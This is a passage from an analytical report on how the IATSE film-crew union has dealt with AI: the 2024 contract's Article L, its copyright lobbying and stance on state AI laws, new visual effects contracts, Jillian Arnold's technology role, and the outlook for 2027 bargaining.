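IATSE (2024) announced on July 18 that members had approved the Basic Agreement with 85.9% of the vote and the Area Standards Agreement with 87.2%. Every local voted in favour, including the Art Directors Guild. Members were voting on a package that also included raises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% over three years and more than $700 million for the health and pension plans, so the result does not show how many of them liked the AI terms. Chris Brandt, a storyboard artist, had expected the contract to pass by a wide margin, even though he saw no future for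 himself in the industry if it did.

Loeb's claim that the contracts contained "critical protections preventing misuse of artificial intelligence from displacing IATSE members" was too strong. The rule on prompts is the only term in Article L that forbids displacement, and a studio can avoid it by hiring fewer people at the start.

### What has happened since August 2024

IATSE promised a campaign to enforce the new contracts, but there is little public evidence of how Article L has worked. In the first-quarter 2026 issue of the *Official Bulletin* (IATSE, 2026), Loeb asked members to tell the union when they saw or heard that AI would be used for work in their department. If they could do the work with the technology, he said, they should "claim it and do the job". This is a practical way to defend jurisdiction, because the union can more easily argue that a task belongs to a craft when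 its members already perform it.

Loeb wrote that the union had largely secured jurisdiction over earlier technologies through bargaining, grievances and arbitration. He cited no case under Article L. He urged members to "learn to use the tools" but did not mention any course from the joint training committee, which should have met by mid-October 2024.

In *Let's talk about … AI and Washington, D.C.*, published in the winter 2026 issue of IATSE Local 695's magazine, the local's president, Jillian Arnold, was still asking members for examples of AI use and ideas for contract language. Arnold had chaired the union's AI subcommittee in the 2024 talks. When IATSE (2026) appointed her to a new technology post in October, it did not report any results from the company meetings. Because of the confidentiality rule, it is hard to tell from the lack of reported results whether the meetings were useful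 or never took place.

The employment figures are inconclusive. Hannan reports that production jobs fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, but does not separate AI from other causes. Article L was in force for only the last 18 of those 40 months. A better test would compare the hours of illustrators, editors and carpenters on similar productions before and after studios adopted AI. Studios already have to count hours to calculate their health contributions, so much of the data should exist.

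## What has the union done since in lawmaking, other contracts and research?

Under the 2024 contract, crew members get no pay when somebody trains AI on their work. IATSE had asked lawmakers to ensure such pay in principle 7, and it began pursuing this within four months of releasing the principles. Since then, its main argument has been that Congress should keep copyright law strong.

### Defending copyrights that members do not own

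The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) opened a study of AI on August 30, 2023, and asked for comments on training, disclosure and the legal status of what AI systems produce. IATSE answered jointly with other entertainment unions through an AFL-CIO body that it had named as a partner in principle 3. On October 30 the Department for Professional Employees, in *DPE's Response to the U.S. Copyright Office AI Study's Request for Information* (2023), took four positions on training:

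- No opt-out system, under which developers could train on any work unless its owner objected. The unions wanted developers to get permission first.
- No compulsory licence, which would let developers use works for a fee without the owner's consent.
- No expansion of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. The unions criticised Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union for granting exemptions to technology companies.
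- A duty on developers to keep and disclose records of their training material. If a union could show that a developer had used a work without recording it, courts should be able to award damages.

Most of these rights would belong to the studios that own the films. In *AI Insight Forum*, her November 29 statement to the Senate, Holtgrewe (2023) explained why IATSE defends them anyway. When a studio licenses a finished film to another company, it owes residuals, which for IATSE members go into the health and pension plans. If viewers turn to a pirated copy or an AI-made imitation, the licence is worth less and the plans receive less. The Department for Professional Employees put residuals for members of five unions, including IATSE, at more than $2.8 billion in 2021, but did not give IATSE's share.

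The argument is weaker when a studio trains a model on its own archive, because the studio has licensed nothing and may owe no residual. The joint comments don't object to this case, and cite Disney's use of its own earlier footage of Harrison Ford for the 2023 Indiana Jones film as an example of how easily a studio can trace what goes into a closed system. A costume designer whose work is in that archive gains nothing from stronger copyright unless a union contract gives her a share.

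The unions favoured collective bargaining. They argued that they were better qualified than any government-backed body to run collective licensing because they had already negotiated formulas for residuals. They opposed a compulsory licence partly because they expected it to lower prices. Congress could reserve part of the compulsory licence fee for crews, but the unions did not discuss this option. Under the free market they preferred, crews get a share of training fees only if the studios agree.

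The comments also covered who can own AI output, and this part may do more for crews' jobs. The unions said that largely machine-generated material should not get copyright, but that work a person shapes with AI should. Under that rule, a studio that wanted to own its creature designs would have to employ someone to shape them, though it might need only one person where it used to hire several.

### How the principles were reused

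Holtgrewe's statement is the clearest evidence that the principles influenced later work and had become the union's standard text for lobbying. She told senators that AI "should not lead to job losses" and should be a tool that complements members' work, which repeats principle 6 almost word for word. She also asked Congress to ensure fair pay when AI systems use workers' creations, which follows principle 7 just as closely.

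The joint comments also refer to "training and upskilling opportunities", new job classifications that might suit union organising, and AI as a possible mandatory subject of bargaining. All three ideas are in IATSE's principles, but they are weaker evidence of the union's influence because other unions in the group could have contributed them independently. The comments are also more cautious on the law, stating that some uses of AI "may constitute" mandatory subjects.

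Holtgrewe described the danger more strongly than the principles had, saying that employers wanted to use generative AI in ways that posed "an existential threat to certain jobs". She said freelance animators could be hired only to correct AI output, and AI could replace the work of art directors, costume designers and audiovisual technicians. She also said that AI was already helping scenic designers and concept artists where workplaces had proper protections. Less than three months later, Loeb told Variety that he wouldn't use the word "threat". Holtgrewe's description was more informative because it limited the worst danger to particular jobs.

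### Federal and state AI laws

The Copyright Office released the AI training part of its report in May 2025. IATSE's *Three US Policy Developments Regarding Artificial Intelligence for Behind-the-Scenes Entertainment Workers* welcomed the finding that training is not automatically fair use and that each case depends on its facts. The office also said that some commercial training goes beyond fair use, especially when developers obtain the works illegally and the output competes with them. The unions had asked for more, since they regarded any unlicensed training copy as a violation unless the law made an exception. The report also does not bind the courts. IATSE said the finding echoed its own position, but this does not show that the unions' comments influenced the office.

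One day after the office released the report, the Trump administration tried to dismiss its director, Shira Perlmutter. IATSE called for her reinstatement and argued that the president had no power to remove her because she worked for the legislative branch. It said the motive was unclear but that it would not be surprised if "tech billionaires" had interfered.

In the same statement IATSE opposed a House Republican plan to stop states from passing or enforcing AI laws for ten years. In June, it joined the AFL-CIO and 18 national labour organisations in asking the Senate to remove the ban from the budget bill. AFL-CIO (2025) told senators that all 50 states had introduced legislation or regulations on AI and related technology, and that around 40 had passed some. Congress rejected the ban, and in December it kept a similar one out of the annual defence bill.

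President Trump then signed an executive order that directed the government to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold federal funds from some of them. IATSE said it was "deeply alarmed". It agreed with the order that the country needs a national framework and that federal policy should protect copyright, but it objected to limiting the states before Congress had passed anything. That objection is consistent with principle 8, in which the union warned that legislation might take years or never arrive.

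The state laws that IATSE praised would do little for most film crews. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people from AI copies of their voice and likeness, which matters far more to singers than to set designers. Colorado's law deals with discrimination by automated systems, a concern in principle 8, and could help a crew member rejected by hiring software. Florida's rules cover political advertising, deepfakes and automated decisions. New York had just passed two laws, which IATSE described as protecting consumers and making AI use in film more transparent. As the union described them, none of these measures would require payment to crews for training data or limit job losses.

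Still, IATSE had reason to defend the states' power to legislate, because later state laws may cover more of its concerns. On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed several bills on AI in the workplace, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had sponsored. But IATSE still needs Congress to act on its demand for pay when work is used to train AI, because copyright is a federal matter.

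On his most recent lobbying trip, in November 2026, Loeb spent two days in Washington urging Congress to pass a film and television jobs bill, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE Leaders Urge Congress to Pass Film and Television Jobs Bill* (2026). He said it would create hundreds of thousands of jobs over the next decade. For a crew member who has had no work for months, such a bill may well be more urgent than rules on AI.

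### Contracts for visual effects and animation workers

Outside the Basic Agreement, IATSE has made the most visible progress in visual effects, where few workers had a union. Effects staff at Marvel Studios voted to join IATSE in 2023, and those at Walt Disney Pictures followed. In 2025 IATSE announced that members at Marvel, Disney and the Avatar films had ratified their first contracts. The Avatar contract has terms on AI, according to Laughing Place's *VFX Workers from Disney, Marvel, and "Avatar" Ratify First Union Contracts*.

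Visual effects workers at Apple Studios took longer to get a contract. *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* (Lang, 2026) reports that a large majority of the 17 in-house workers signed union cards in June 2024. Apple did not recognise the union voluntarily, so the NLRB held an election that August, and all 12 people who voted chose IATSE. They had a contract by the autumn of 2026, more than two years after they began organising. It sets minimum pay for every job title and provides health and pension benefits, with contributions backdated to January 1, 2026.

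The Apple contract adopts the AI protections in the Basic Agreement, so IATSE did not have to negotiate them from scratch for a group of 17 people. The workers also get the weaknesses of Article L. A data wrangler, who records camera and lens settings on set for the effects artists, could still lose the next job if software did the recording. The workers' annual raises will follow those in the Basic Agreement, but if IATSE gets a better AI article in 2027, they will benefit only if their own contract adopts it too.

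These contracts only loosely fit principle 5, which committed IATSE to organising new kinds of jobs, because effects coordinators and camera operators are not new occupations that AI created. The union is mostly responding to an earlier change, the growth of computer effects outside its contracts. The organising may still matter for AI, because effects departments are a likely place for a studio to put people who generate and correct images.

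Laughing Place notes that the first three contracts cover only people whom Marvel, Disney or Lightstorm Entertainment, the company behind Avatar, employs directly. If a studio sends a sequence to an outside effects company, the agreements don't protect that company's artists. Under Principle 6, employers should not use technology to get around the union, but they can also do that by outsourcing work, without any change in technology.

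The Animation Guild went into its own 2024 talks with the results of its survey on generative AI and entertainment jobs. Variety reported that three-quarters of the executives and managers who answered said generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their part of the company, though it had also helped to create new job titles. By 2026, according to the survey's forecast, AI would affect enough of the tasks in 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs, about 21.4% of the total, for employers to merge, replace or eliminate those jobs. This was a forecast of exposure to AI, so it included jobs that might be merged with others as well as jobs that might disappear. It was still closer to the assessment of jobs at risk that IATSE promised in principle 2 than anything the union's commission had published.

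The guild's president, Jeanette Moreno King, said the guild would draw on language that the writers, actors and IATSE had won, and add terms specific to animation. Variety expected the borrowed terms to include regular meetings on AI and protection from copyright lawsuits. Both were already in Article L, and neither would prevent job loss. Any protection against that would have to come from the animation terms, which the guild did not disclose at the time.

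### Arnold's appointment and the Mozilla partnership

In October 2026, IATSE (2026) made Jillian Arnold its first Labor and Technology Intelligence Officer. Loeb called her "a leader on artificial intelligence and its impact on the labor movement" and said she would represent members in the United States and Canada on public policy and on problems at work.

Arnold is a video engineer who has worked on the Oscars and on broadcasts of NASA missions. She will take part in contract negotiations, retraining and government policy, according to The Hollywood Reporter, quoted in Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved* (2026). Her job is broad for one person and covers most of the eight principles. But IATSE now has someone whose main responsibility is technology, whereas the 2023 commission depended on union officers with other jobs.

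The post also has a practical purpose in Canada. John Lewis, the union's director of Canadian affairs, pointed out that companies may use some AI systems in one place but not in another. For example, a studio could try an editing system in Vancouver before bringing it to Los Angeles. If Arnold hears about the trial from Canadian members, negotiators in Los Angeles can ask about it before the studio has made its plans.

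Arnold had been speaking to AI researchers before her appointment. *AI in Hollywood* (Arnold, 2024), a talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, described how film crews were dealing with the technology. She now wants crew members to help create AI tools. This is a more ambitious aim than any in the principles, which deal with training people to use the tools and negotiating over their effects. A sound mixer who helps design a program might persuade its makers to leave some decisions to the operator. Once a studio has bought the finished product, the union can only negotiate over how people use it.

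IATSE announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation on December 4, 2026. The two organisations plan to study how AI affects jobs, crafts, working conditions, privacy and creative work, and Arnold said they could also "create worker-centric technologies". Mozilla's Ziyaad Bhorat said most of the technology industry's efforts in Hollywood had focused on studios and stars, and argued that change has to happen among the crews instead.

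IATSE did not mention the 2023 principles in the announcement, but the partnership is the kind of research it promised in principle 2. It comes more than three years after the union promised to identify the most vulnerable crafts "urgently". The partners say details will follow, but they have not yet published a timetable, budget or method. The Basic Agreement is due to expire on July 31, 2027, so they have less than eight months to produce anything the negotiators could use. They might have time to survey members on which tasks studios have already handed to AI, but a careful study of lost jobs would probably take longer.

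### What the studios might accept in 2027

Loeb and IATSE have said little in public about what they will ask for on AI. Arnold came closest to stating a position at a panel in Irvine, California, in October 2026, described in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood's digital script*. She said crews had nothing against new tools but would "refuse to let technology be used to erase the human craft". She wanted technical training for crews and a say in how studios use automated tools on set. Earlier that year, in the magazine of IATSE Local 695, she had conceded that involving workers "may temper the pace". These statements don't commit the union to seeking a right to refuse AI or minimum crew sizes, the two protections that critics of the 2024 deal most wanted.

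The writers' 2026 contract suggests that studios are more willing to discuss AI than to pay for using scripts to train it. *Navigating Guild and Union AI Positions*, an article by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, says the writers may meet with each company twice a year about its use of generative AI. It says the deal also covers "potential remuneration" if anyone uses scripts to train AI systems sold to the public. However, Quartz (2026) reports that the studios did not agree to pay for training and that the writers dropped the demand. The writers focused instead on health care, since their health fund was about $200 million short.

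IATSE can already ask for meetings every three months, so it would gain nothing by matching the writers' schedule. Its case for training payments would also be harder to make than the writers', because a script has one or a few credited authors, while hundreds of people may have contributed to the look and sound of a film. The union could avoid dividing the money among individuals by asking studios to pay it into the health and pension plans, as they do with residuals. But if those plans need money in 2027, IATSE may put health care first, as the writers did.

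The actors were instead seeking a "Tilly tax" in March 2026, a charge on the use of AI-generated characters (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*). A similar charge on generated concept art or automated editing would benefit crews by reducing what a studio saves when it hires fewer people. In early June the actors ratified a four-year contract that their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers. More than 90% of the votes were in favour, on a turnout of about 19% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

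According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the AMPTP, which represents the studios, at first considered it too early to negotiate over AI in 2023 because the companies did not know how they would use it. By April 2026 both sides seemed willing to work on the subject together. But IATSE may find it harder to apply pressure, because the actors will still be under contract when the Basic Agreement expires, so Matthew Loeb can't count on them to strike at the same time as the crews.
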